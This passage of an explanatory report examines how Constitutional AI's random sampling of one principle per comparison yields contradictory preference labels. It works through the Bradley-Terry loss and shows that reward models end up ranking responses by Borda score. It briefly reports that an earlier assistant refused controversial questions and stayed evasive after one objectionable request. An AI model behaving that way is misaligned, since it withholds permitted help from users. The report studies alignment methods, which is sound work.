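# Contradictory preference labels from randomly sampled constitutional principles

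## How does Constitutional AI turn written principles into preference labels?

Constitutional AI is a method for training a language model to avoid harmful responses. Its developers write a short list of principles, the constitution, and a language model uses them to judge which of two responses is better. These judgements replace the human ones that earlier methods relied on. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* (December 2022), where they trained an assistant with no human labels for harm. Crowdworkers found it less harmful than assistants trained with the older method at a given level of helpfulness. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert credits the paper with starting the wider practice of training on AI feedback.

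In the original method, Bai and colleagues drew one constitutional principle at random for each comparison, and a model judged the pair of responses by that principle alone. The verdict can therefore depend on the draw, because a principle about harm may favour a blunt refusal while a principle about courtesy may favour a friendlier answer. The training data includes the verdict but not the principle, so the preference model learns from labels that can contradict one another, with no record of why. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a long explanatory document.

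### Reward models and policies

Constitutional AI takes most of its method from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning gives a system's behaviour a numerical reward and adjusts the system to earn more of it. For many tasks, nobody can write down a formula for the reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari-playing agents, and asked which clip was better. In some domains, people found this easier than giving absolute scores. The researchers then trained a neural network to learn a reward function that explained these choices, and trained the agent to maximise that reward.

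With language models, written responses take the place of clips. The reward model, which Bai and colleagues call a preference model, takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. The policy is the language model being trained, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Anthropic's earlier paper *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) used pairs of better and worse samples to train models that give each sample one quality score, and pointed out that such scores could serve as rewards.

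Constitutional AI reuses a method from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), published eight months earlier. Crowdworkers talked with a model and saw two candidate responses at each turn. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the more helpful response. Workers on the harmlessness task tried to bait the model into saying something harmful ("red teaming") and picked the more harmful response.

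### Why the team wanted written principles

The assistant from that earlier work often refused to answer controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could keep giving evasive answers for the rest of the conversation. Bai and colleagues attributed this to the crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts. They also objected that human labels are hard to inspect. RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of them, and even when developers publish the labels, there are too many for anyone to understand their combined effect. Anyone can read a page of English instructions, and a developer who wants different behaviour can rewrite an instruction without commissioning new human labels. In an April 2023 policy memo, *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic added that the method takes less time and money and does not expose crowdworkers to offensive text.

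The team chose the principles for research purposes, in a way it called fairly ad hoc. Claude's constitution at the time was a different list.

The method depends on a language model being able to recognise harm. To test this, the team asked models of various sizes to choose between the two responses in each of 438 pairs, and compared the results with those of reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. Larger language models did better, especially when they reasoned step by step before answering. The team expected models above 52 billion parameters to be competitive with the reward models trained on human labels.

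### The first stage: critiques and revisions

Constitutional AI has a supervised stage and a reinforcement learning stage, and both sample principles at random. In the supervised stage, the team gave red-team prompts to a model trained only for helpfulness. In one example, the prompt was a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model's first response recommended an app. The team then instructed the model to criticise its response and, in a separate step, to write a better one. The revised response called the hacking an invasion of privacy and advised against it.

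Each principle in this stage consists of a critique instruction and a matching revision instruction. The team wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each of the four revision steps per prompt, so a response might be revised first to remove misogyny and then to remove criminal advice. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the 182,831 red-team prompts, and a language model generated the other 140,335. The team then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, along with ordinary helpful responses to keep it useful.

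The principles sampled in this stage affect the wording of the revised responses, but they produce no preference labels because the stage never records one response as better than another.

### The second stage: from a principle to a label

The fine-tuned model writes two responses to each red-team prompt. Another model, the feedback model, then receives each pair as a multiple-choice question. The feedback model is typically a pretrained language model that has not been trained as an assistant. The question contains the conversation so far, one principle, the two responses as options (A) and (B), and the opening words of an answer for the feedback model to complete.

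This stage uses a separate list of 16 principles, each an instruction for choosing between responses. Many overlap. One is to choose the less harmful response, the one that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. Another is also to choose the less harmful response, but it includes a warning against preachy or overly reactive answers. A third is to choose the more age-appropriate and family-friendly response. Two others are to choose the response with a friendlier or a more cordial manner, with no mention of harm.

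For each comparison, the team drew one of the 16 principles at random, a procedure this report calls principle sampling. Before the question, they placed a few worked examples in the same format, each with a pre-written pair of responses and its own independently drawn principle. The principles in the examples can therefore differ from the one in the question. In a variant where the feedback model reasons before it answers, the reasoning and answer in each example are fixed, and only the principle changes with the draw. These examples show the same verdict whatever the principle, so they would, if anything, weaken the influence of the question's principle on the label.

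To get a label, the team did not ask for a verdict in words. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, so they took the probabilities of the two answers and rescaled them to sum to 1:

$$q = \frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{A}) + P(\text{B})}$$

Suppose the feedback model gives (A) a probability of 0.42 and (B) a probability of 0.18, with the remaining 0.40 spread over other continuations. Then $q = 0.42/(0.42 + 0.18) = 0.7$, so the dataset records the pair with a preference label of 0.7 in favour of the first response.

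A label like this, between 0 and 1, is a soft label, while a hard label is exactly 0 or 1, such as a crowdworker's choice or 0.7 rounded up to 1. Christiano and colleagues had already used a label of one half when a rater called two clips equally good. Bai and colleagues used soft labels because they expected the probabilities to be well calibrated, so that the favoured response would be the better one in about 70% of pairs labelled 0.7. When the feedback model reasoned first, it nearly always gave one option a probability close to 1, so the team clamped the labels to between 0.4 and 0.6.

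The team made one comparison for each of the 182,831 red-team prompts. The AI labeller therefore applied each principle to about 11,400 pairs on average, and it never judged the same pair under a second principle. The team then added 135,296 helpfulness comparisons, which crowdworkers had labelled without a constitution. AI labels make up about 57% of the 318,127 total, including all the labels about harm.

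### From labels to scores

A preference label describes a pair, but a reward model has to score one response at a time. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the two. It assumes that every response has a score $r$ and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. Suppose two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt $x$ have the scores $r_1 = r(x,y_1)$ and $r_2 = r(x,y_2)$. The probability that the first is preferred, written $P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$, is then

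$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \text{where } \Delta = r_1 - r_2$$

The second fraction is the logistic function of the gap, $\sigma(\Delta)$. If the scores are 2 and 1, the first response is preferred with probability $e^2/(e^2 + e^1) \approx 7.39/10.11$, or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%, because the probability depends only on the gap. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points likewise predicts how often one player beats the other. A gap of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

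The reward model is a language model that outputs a score at the end of a response. Training adjusts its parameters to make its predicted win probabilities agree with the labels, and the measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\,q \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-q)\log\bigl(1-\sigma(\Delta)\bigr)$$

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), a paper on more general preference models, uses the same loss for soft labels. With a hard label of 1, the second term vanishes and the loss is $-\log \sigma(\Delta)$. Minimising the sum of these losses is equivalent to maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the parameters that make the observed preferences most probable.

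At a gap of 1, a hard label for the higher-scoring response costs 0.31, and a hard label for the lower-scoring one costs 1.31, so a confident prediction that turns out wrong is expensive. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is $\sigma(\Delta) - q$, and training moves the gap in the direction that lowers the loss. With a soft label of 0.7 and a gap of 1, the slope is $0.73 - 0.70 = 0.03$, and the gap shrinks slightly. It settles where the prediction equals the label, at

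$$\Delta = \log\frac{q}{1-q} = \log\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

With a soft label, the loss is lowest when the gap between the two scores equals the log-odds of the label. With a hard label of 1, the loss has no minimum because its slope stays negative however wide the gap, so training keeps pushing the scores apart until other comparisons counteract it or training ends.

For a soft label, the log-odds equal $\log P(\text{A}) - \log P(\text{B})$, the difference between the log-probabilities that the feedback model assigned to the two options. A reward model that fitted a single pair perfectly would reproduce that difference as the gap between its two scores. The principle behind the label appears in neither the formula nor the loss, because the reward model's input is only the prompt and the response.

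In the April 2022 paper, Bai and colleagues tested how well real reward models follow the formula by checking whether score gaps predicted how often a model agreed with crowdworkers. A reward model trained only on helpfulness data was very well calibrated. One trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly under-confident, meaning that it agreed with crowdworkers a little more often than its score gaps predicted.

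### Training the policy

In the last step, the policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization, adjusts the policy towards responses that score higher. The policy started as the fine-tuned model from the first stage, which had also written the response pairs, so that its early responses would resemble those the reward model was trained on. Training used the 318,127 prompts from the first stage and another 965,442 that a language model had generated.

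Bai and colleagues kept the training settings of the April paper, in which the reward was the score minus a small penalty:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{PM}} - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{policy}_0)$$

Here $r_{\text{PM}}$ is the reward model's score, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from its starting point. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.001 and the divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was usually less than a tenth of a score point. Training therefore pushed the policy almost entirely towards responses that the reward model scored highly. In the April paper, Bai and colleagues wrote that they had no good reason beyond precedent for using the raw score as the reward, and suggested that penalising bad behaviour more strongly might improve the policy's worst responses.

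## When do two principles give the same pair opposite labels?

Nearly all of the 16 labelling principles that Bai and colleagues wrote ask for the response that is less harmful, more ethical or more polite. Three also warn against being preachy, accusatory or condescending, so a response that scolds the user can win under one principle and lose under another. The team added this wording to discourage the over-reactive answers that over-trained assistants tended to give, and thought it helped.

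### A pair that can receive either label

One of the 16 principles, called the harm principle here, is to choose the less harmful response, considering whether either response encourages illegal, unethical or immoral activity. Another, the tone principle, is also to choose the less harmful response, but to avoid answers that are "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive".

For example, a user might complain that a flatmate keeps stealing their food and ask how to get revenge. Response A lectures the user that revenge is always wrong and that wanting it is a sign of poor character. Response B is sympathetic and recommends a frank talk and a labelled shelf, then adds that a decoy sandwich full of chilli sauce might also get the message across.

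Under the harm principle, the lecture (A) should win because it encourages nothing bad, while the sandwich prank (B) could hurt somebody. Suppose the feedback model gives A a probability of 0.54 and B 0.06. After rescaling, the label for A is 0.54/0.60 = 0.9. Under the tone principle, the lecture is the kind of answer to avoid, and the prank is minor. If the probabilities are now 0.07 for A and 0.63 for B, the label for A is 0.07/0.70 = 0.1.

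The log-odds of these labels are about 2.2 and −2.2. Training therefore pushes the reward model to score the lecture about 2.2 points above the friendly answer if the harm principle is drawn, and about 2.2 points below it if the tone principle is drawn. Each label correctly answers the question that the feedback model received.

Flips like this are easy to produce on purpose. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to generate more than 20,000 paired examples in which the better of two responses changes with the stated criterion. For a prompt requesting an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one criterion rewards verified nutritional and historical facts, and the other rewards attention to the effect on the food industry. The researchers designed the pairs so that nobody could predict the preference without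 knowing the criterion, so the dataset can't be used to estimate how often ordinary pairs flip.

### Genuine conflict, irrelevance and inconsistency

The two principles conflict on the flatmate pair because they favour different responses. Opposite labels can also arise without such a conflict, when a principle has little to do with the pair or when the feedback model applies a single principle inconsistently.

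A sampled principle may be irrelevant to the prompt because Constitutional AI does not explicitly check whether a rule applies to the case at hand, as He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* that random selection could bias the labels, and compare it to a judge applying traffic law to a cybercrime case. One of the original 16 principles concerns toxicity, racism, sexism and social bias, which have little bearing on stolen food. The feedback model must still choose (A) or (B), so its answer may be close to a guess, and a second irrelevant principle may lead it to the opposite answer.

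A single principle can also produce inconsistent labels if its wording is ambiguous. He and colleagues give the example of a rule to minimise harm, which a model could read as covering only physical harm or as including emotional and reputational harm. The lecture to the flatmate's victim is harmless and the chilli sandwich is not if only physical harm counts, but the friendly answer might win if the insult to the user's character counts too. He and colleagues tried rewriting ambiguous rules and giving models explicit instructions on how to interpret them, using 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a dataset of real chatbot conversations. Both changes made a panel of models significantly more consistent in its judgements, so part of the problem lies in the wording.

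Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much verdicts vary under a fixed principle. Six language models applied principles to pairs of responses, choosing the first response, the second, or "not applicable". When the same model judged the same principles again, it agreed with itself on whether a principle applied in 87.0% of cases. When it judged the principle applicable both times, it picked the same response 80.5% of the time. Different models picked the same response only about 72% of the time. The researchers attribute much of that extra disagreement to real differences in how models interpret the text.

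If a model departs from its usual verdict with probability $e$, independently on each run, two runs agree with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$. An agreement rate of 80.5% then gives $e \approx 0.11$, so only about one verdict in nine would be a departure.

That figure does not carry over directly to the original Constitutional AI labels. Clifford and colleagues used often vague principles that language models had extracted from existing preference data. Bai and colleagues also computed their labels from the probabilities of the two options, so repeating an identical question should return nearly the same number. The labels could still vary with the principles drawn for the worked examples or the order of the two responses. When the feedback model reasons first, they also vary with the sampled reasoning.

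### What a soft label can reveal

When a pair has opposite labels under two principles, the distance of each label from 0.5 helps to show whether the principles conflict or have no bearing on the pair. The harm and tone principles gave 0.9 and 0.1, while two irrelevant principles would be more likely to give something like 0.55 and 0.45.

| Source of the opposite labels | Soft labels | Score gaps they imply | Rounded to hard labels | Clamped to 0.4–0.6 |
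|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine conflict | 0.9 and 0.1 | +2.2 and −2.2 | 1 and 0 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| Irrelevant principles | 0.55 and 0.45 | +0.2 and −0.2 | 1 and 0 | 0.55 and 0.45 |

Rounding makes a near-guess look as certain as a considered judgment. Clamping, which Bai and colleagues applied in the variant with step-by-step reasoning, has a similar but milder effect. It shrinks the difference between the implied score gaps in a genuine conflict from 4.4 points to about 0.8.

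Even without clamping, a label near 0.5 may come from a relevant principle whose two criteria favour different responses. For example, a feedback model applying the tone principle would give 0.5 if it weighed the chilli sauce and the sermon equally. An irrelevant principle can also produce a label far from 0.5. Clifford and colleagues argue that a language model acting as judge can add missing criteria and settle conflicts using its own background preferences, and Pitis and colleagues found that models often ignore or confuse the context they receive. Such a model might give 0.9 to whichever response it favours by default, whatever the principle. Two irrelevant principles would then give the same label, and the label would flip only when a relevant principle overrode the default.

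Soft labels cannot distinguish a genuine conflict between principles from a confident misreading of one. If a model gives 0.9 on one reading of the harm principle and 0.1 on another, the scores look the same as a conflict between two principles. Only repeated judgements under the same principle would show the difference.

A more direct way to identify irrelevance is to let the feedback model label a principle as not relevant. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) infers principles that might explain existing preference data. A language model labels each principle, for each pair, as favouring the first response, favouring the second or not relevant. By default, the method discards any principle that is relevant to less than 10% of the pairs. The original Constitutional AI format has no "not relevant" option, so its labels mix judgments based on the principle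 with guesses.

### Why the contradiction does not show in the data

All of these comparisons require at least two labels for the same pair, but Bai and colleagues made only one comparison per prompt. The flatmate pair would therefore enter the dataset with 0.9 or 0.1, never both, and the conflict would be spread across similar prompts. For example, the lecture might win the flatmate pair under the harm principle, while the friendly answer might win for a question about a thieving colleague under the tone principle. Anyone reading the two records could easily attribute the different results to the prompts.

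A reader can't reliably infer the principle behind a label from the label alone. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) gives an example from a human-labelled dataset. A user writes the nonsense sentence "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and both responses politely ask for clarification. The annotator preferred the longer one, explaining that the shorter one seemed dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase in English. Without that explanation, a reader would probably attribute the choice to the longer response's greater detail, which also fits the label.

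Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this kind of missing information hidden context: anything that affects the preference label but is not an input to the reward model. In Constitutional AI the hidden context is the drawn principle. If $z$ stands for the principle and $q_z$ for the label it produces on a given pair, the average label over the draw is

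$$\bar q = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{z=1}^{16} q_z$$

With hard labels, $\bar q$ is just the share of principles that favour the first response. If 10 of the 16 favour response A, a single draw gives A the win with probability 10/16, or 62.5%. Two independent draws give opposite labels when one lands among the 10 and the other among the 6, which can happen in either order:

$$2 \times \frac{10}{16} \times \frac{6}{16} = \frac{120}{256} \approx 47\%$$

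If 16 principles split 8 to 8 on a pair, two independent draws give opposite labels 50% of the time, the highest possible rate. The rate is still 47% for a 10 to 6 split, but it falls to 30% for 13 to 3 and 12% for 15 to 1.

The feedback model's inconsistency adds the most disagreement when the principles agree. Suppose the model departs from its usual verdict 11% of the time, the rate derived above. When all 16 principles favour the same response, two labels on the pair then disagree about 20% of the time instead of never. With the 10 to 6 split, disagreement rises only from 47% to 48%. A single label therefore gives little indication of whether it came from conflicting principles or an inconsistent model.

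### A draw that the prompt does not reveal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback already had hidden context. Anthropic's earlier reward models trained on helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons together, with no record of which criterion a worker had used. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this mixture as their main example. But the harmlessness comparisons came from red teaming, so the criterion was very likely harmlessness if the prompt asks for help with hacking, and probably helpfulness if it asks for a recipe. A reward model can learn to apply the matching criterion to each kind of prompt.

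Each of the 16 principles is equally likely to be sampled for every pair, so the pair itself gives no clue to which one produced its label. For example, nothing in the flatmate's story makes the harm principle more likely than the tone principle to have produced its label. More data and a larger reward model could improve the estimate of the average label, but they could not identify which principle was sampled for a given pair.

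Combining the helpfulness and harmlessness data left considerable uncertainty in the scores, even though the prompts carried information about the criterion. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number, then calculated how much of the variation in scores the visible text explained. In one version of the model, the text explained a 0.89 share of the variation for helpfulness data alone and 0.77 for harmlessness data alone, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The researchers did not run this test on labels from randomly drawn principles.

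Constitutional AI contains both kinds of hidden context, because its reward model also trained on the human helpfulness labels.

### How often do principles conflict?

Nobody appears to have published a disagreement rate for the original 16 principles. Bai and colleagues do not report one, and it can't be calculated from their dataset, which has only one label per pair. To measure it, someone would have to label the same pairs again under each principle.

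The closest measurement, in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025), uses a different list of principles. It consists of 21 statements from Collective Constitutional AI, a project in which about 1,000 American adults helped to draft a constitution. The statements range from being helpful and avoiding harm to supporting democracy and rejecting conspiracy theories. GPT-4o judged pairs of responses under each statement separately and could answer that neither response was better. The pairs came from two datasets used in safety training, with 2,354 from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's human-labelled data and 16,422 from PKU-SafeRLHF.

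Buyl and colleagues sorted the pairs into three groups. A pair shows consensus if at least one principle favors a response and none favors the other, conflict if at least two principles favor different responses, and indifference if no principle favors either. They found conflict in 15–20% of pairs. Each of the 21 principles favored neither response in more than half of the pairs in both datasets.

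In one conflicting pair, a user with no work experience wants help inventing some for a job as a lawyer. One response asks whether the résumé is bad because the user has not done the things it claims. The principles against giving professional advice and for the common good favoured this response. The other response offers to help fix the résumé, and the principles about being helpful and non-threatening favoured it. The remaining 17 principles are not listed as favouring either response.

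The 15–20% rate counts a pair as a conflict even if only two of the 21 principles disagree, so it is higher than the chance that two randomly drawn principles oppose each other. On any conflicting pair, two independent draws can oppose each other at most half the time, so they should do so on no more than about 10% of all pairs. The true figure is probably much lower, because most principles are indifferent to most pairs. On the résumé pair, two draws would oppose each other less than 2% of the time, and at least one would be indifferent 96% of the time.

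The original format forced a choice, so those indifferent principles would still have produced labels. If those labels were guesses, irrelevant principles could reverse more labels than conflicting ones do, at least with a list as varied as this one. If GPT-4o instead fell back on a stable default, the labels would look more consistent than the principles justify. Buyl and colleagues did not force a choice, so their data cannot show which would happen.

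The original 16 principles would probably give different numbers. Most are general statements about harm and manners, so fewer should be irrelevant to a prompt designed to provoke harm. Many are also close paraphrases of one another, which should make conflict rarer, whereas the Collective Constitutional AI statements include one that puts the common good above individual preferences and another that puts individual liberty above collective welfare. On the other hand, the original list's tone warnings apply whenever a refusal is at stake, and red-team prompts produce many refusals. For any list, Buyl and colleagues expect more specific principles to conflict less often but be indifferent more often, and they expect adding principles to reduce indifference but probably increase conflict.

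## What does a Bradley-Terry reward model learn from the mixed labels?

For a single pair of responses, the reward model learns the average of the labels that the 16 principles would give. For a larger set, it learns to rank responses by Borda score, the probability that a response beats a randomly chosen rival. This ranking can place one response below another that it beats under most of the principles. Both results are mathematically exact, but they describe Constitutional AI only approximately.

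### One pair and sixteen principles

The cross-entropy loss has a shorter form that shows what happens when labels conflict. Since $\log \sigma(\Delta) = \Delta - \log(1+e^{\Delta})$ and $\log(1-\sigma(\Delta)) = -\log(1+e^{\Delta})$, the loss for a label $q$ and a score gap $\Delta$ is

$$L(q, \Delta) = \log(1+e^{\Delta}) - q\,\Delta$$

The label appears only once, multiplied by the gap, so the loss is linear in the label. The average loss over the 16 principles is therefore the loss for the average label:

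$$\frac{1}{16}\sum_{z=1}^{16} L(q_z, \Delta) = \log(1+e^{\Delta}) - \bar q\,\Delta = L(\bar q, \Delta)$$

In the flatmate pair, the label for the lecture was 0.9 under the harm principle and 0.1 under the tone principle. If the reward model currently scores the lecture 1 point higher, the loss is 0.413 with the first label and 1.213 with the second, for an average of 0.813. A single label of 0.5, the average of the two labels, also gives a loss of 0.813.

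The same argument applies to neural network training updates. The update for a pair is proportional to $\sigma(\Delta) - q$ times the gradient of the gap with respect to the network's parameters. Neither $\sigma(\Delta)$ nor that gradient depends on the principle drawn. So at any point in training, drawing one principle at random gives on average the same update as judging the pair under all 16 principles and averaging the labels. This holds for any network architecture and does not require the labels to follow the Bradley-Terry model.

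The two procedures differ in variance. Suppose the two flatmate responses currently have equal scores and the constitution contains only the harm and tone principles. The slope $\sigma(\Delta) - q$ is −0.4 if the harm principle is drawn, which raises the lecture's score, and +0.4 if the tone principle is drawn, which lowers it. With the average label, the slope is zero. With random draws, the opposing updates cancel only over many draws.

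Sampling one principle per pair makes the labels noisier but requires one judgement per pair instead of 16. If Bai and colleagues had labelled each pair under every principle, their 182,831 judgements would have covered only about 11,400 pairs.

If a pair shares neither of its responses with any other pair, its fitted gap is the log-odds of its average label, the same gap that a single soft label of that value would give. With hard labels, if 10 of the 16 principles favour a response, the average is 0.625 and the gap is 0.51. An even split gives a gap of zero. Averaging the labels before converting them to a gap gives a different result from averaging the gaps. For example, labels of 0.9 and 0.3 correspond to gaps of 2.20 and −0.85, which average 0.67, but the average label of 0.6 gives a gap of only 0.41. The more confident label, 0.9, therefore has less influence than it would if the gaps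 were averaged.

Rounding the labels before training can also change the result. Suppose three principles give labels of 0.9, 0.45 and 0.45. Their average is 0.6, which favours the first response. If the developers round each label, the labels become 1, 0 and 0, and their average of 0.33 favours the second. Rounding the average instead would be a majority vote before training, which is a third aggregation rule.

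### Several responses with one score each

In theory, pairs are rarely independent, because a response may be compared with several others but has only one score. Among three responses, any two of the score gaps determine the third. If A scores 1 point above B and B scores 1 point above C, then A must score 2 points above C.

The averaged labels can break this rule even if each principle's labels follow it. Suppose one principle gives A, B and C scores of 4, 2 and 0, while another is irrelevant to them and labels every pair 0.5. Each principle's labels fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. If each principle is equally likely to be drawn, A beats B with average probability 0.69, and B beats C with the same probability. Both correspond to a score gap of 0.80, so A should score 1.60 above C. But the average label for A against C is 0.74, which corresponds to a gap of only 1.05, so no set of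 scores reproduces all three averages.

Xing (2026) proves in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that a Bradley-Terry model can fit a set of preferences exactly only if their log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons, such as A against B, B against C and C against A. In human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two anonymous language models, Xing found loops whose sums differed from zero by more than sampling noise could explain.

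When no exact fit exists, training settles on a compromise. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out which one. For each pair, the average loss equals a constant plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the average label $\bar q$ and the model's predicted probability $p = \sigma(\Delta)$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\bar q \,\|\, p) = \bar q \log\frac{\bar q}{p} + (1-\bar q)\log\frac{1-\bar q}{1-p}$$

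The divergence is zero when the prediction matches the average label and grows as they move apart. Training minimises the sum of these divergences, with each pair weighted by how many times it occurs in the data.

The constant is the entropy of the average label, a measure of its uncertainty, and no reward model can have an average loss below it without knowing which principle produced each label. For the flatmate pair, whose average label is 0.5, the constant is 0.69. A model that knew the principle could reach 0.33, so hiding the principle raises the lowest possible loss by 0.37.

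### The Borda theorem

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained on labels with hidden context orders responses exactly by their Borda scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter proof that uses only the slope of the loss.

Take one prompt and a fixed pool of possible responses. Two responses at a time come out of the pool, independently and at random, and $w(z)$ is the share of draws that produce response $z$. Write $\bar q(y,z)$ for the average label in favour of $y$ when it meets $z$. If a response happens to meet itself, count the result as a tie, so that $\bar q(y,y) = 1/2$. The Borda score of $y$ is its average result against the pool:

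$$B(y) = \sum_z w(z)\,\bar q(y,z)$$

Now suppose that training has found the scores $r$ with the lowest possible loss, and that each response has its own score, free to move without affecting the others. A small change in the score of $y$ alters only the comparisons that involve $y$. In each of them, the slope of the loss is the predicted probability minus the average label, $\sigma(r(y)-r(z)) - \bar q(y,z)$. At the lowest point these slopes, weighted by how often each rival appears, must add up to zero. Otherwise a small move in one direction would reduce the loss further. Therefore

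$$\sum_z w(z)\,\sigma\bigl(r(y)-r(z)\bigr) = \sum_z w(z)\,\bar q(y,z) = B(y)$$

The equation means that any errors the fitted model makes on individual pairs cancel out for each response, so the model predicts every response's average win rate correctly.

The left-hand side depends on $y$ only through its score. Replace that score with a variable $t$ and call the result $f$:

$$f(t) = \sum_z w(z)\,\sigma\bigl(t-r(z)\bigr)$$

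Every term increases with $t$, so $f$ does too. The equation above becomes $B(y) = f(r(y))$ for every response in the pool, and $f$ is the same for each response because self-comparisons count as ties. Since $f$ is increasing, one response has a higher score $r(y)$ than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. The two rankings are therefore identical, which completes the proof.

The proof doesn't require the labels to come from a Bradley-Terry model, though earlier versions assumed they did. Halpern and colleagues trace the win-rate equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Ford in 1957. Anderson and colleagues stated the link with Borda's rule in 2009, in a form close to the modern theorem, and Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to reward models.

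The proof assumes that the loss has a minimum. If every principle prefers one response to all its rivals and the labels are hard, the loss keeps falling as that response's score rises, so there is no finite solution. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore add a small penalty on large scores, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y r(y)^2$. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that with equal shares the penalty adds a term $\lambda r(y)$ to the predicted win rate in the equation. The sum of the two still increases with the score, so the model still ranks responses by Borda score.

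Siththaranjan and colleagues also checked the theorem numerically, using numbers between 0 and 1 as the alternatives. Below 0.8, each alternative's value was the number itself. From 0.8 upwards, a hidden coin flip made its value either twice the number or zero. By direct calculation, the Borda score rises to 0.9 just below the threshold and then drops to 0.45, because the upper alternatives lose to everything below the threshold half the time. The learned scores closely followed the Borda scores.

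### How a majority can lose

A small example shows what this ranking does to conflicting principles. Suppose a constitution has five principles, and the prompt is again the request for revenge on a food-stealing flatmate. There are now three responses:

- A is the lecture against revenge.
- B is friendly advice to have a frank talk and label the shelf.
- C is the same friendly advice with the chilli sandwich added.

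Three harm principles rank A above B above C. Two tone principles rank B above C above A, because they also penalize the prank (C) but penalize the lecture (A) more. The labels are hard, and each pair is equally common.

A beats B under three principles out of five, or 60% of labels. A beats C by the same margin. B beats C under all five. Adding each response's average labels against its two rivals gives its Borda total:

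- A: 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2
- B: 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4
- C: 0.4 + 0 = 0.4

B therefore ranks first under the theorem, although three of the five principles rank A first.

To find the scores themselves, fix C at 0, since only gaps matter, and solve the win-rate equations for the other two:

$$\sigma(r_A - r_B) + \sigma(r_A) = 1.2, \qquad \sigma(r_B - r_A) + \sigma(r_B) = 1.4$$

The solution is $r_A \approx 1.24$ and $r_B \approx 1.55$. Substituting back gives 0.424 + 0.776 = 1.200 for A and 0.576 + 0.824 = 1.400 for B, as required.

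| Pair | Average label | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 42% |
| A beats C | 60% | 78% |
| B beats C | 100% | 82% |

Each prediction is wrong by about 18 percentage points. For A, the model predicts too few wins against B and too many against C, and the two errors cancel. The same happens for B and for C.

The model cannot fit these labels exactly. A beats each of B and C 60% of the time, so both should score 0.41 below A, and the model would then predict an even contest between B and C. But all five principles prefer B to C. Those scores give a total loss of 2.04 over the three pairs, compared with 1.68 for the best fit. Scoring A and B equally, with both well above C, gives 1.69, and any fit that puts A above B has a higher loss than that. B finishes first because raising its score improves the fit to its unanimous win over C by more than it worsens the fit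 to A's 60% win rate over B.

Adding C to the pool reverses the model's ranking of A and B. With only A and B, the fitted gap is the log-odds of 0.6, or 0.41 in A's favour. With C, it is 0.31 in B's favour, although every principle still ranks A and B as before. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses the same pattern of preferences, with five people choosing among three colours. The majority's favourite colour collects 6 pairwise wins and the runner-up collects 7, so the runner-up ranks first. Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard this as a defect because they think a method of combining preferences should choose the majority's favourite, and an option that nobody puts first should not affect the choice between the other two.

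The flatmate example makes the result look more reasonable, since friendly advice without a prank is arguably the best of the three answers. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda's rule as favouring broad acceptability over narrower majority support. B is never last, while A is last under two principles.

### The mix of rivals

The Borda score is an average over rivals, so it depends on which rivals a response meets. In the example, each response had an equal share of the pool. With unequal shares, the difference between the Borda scores of A and B is

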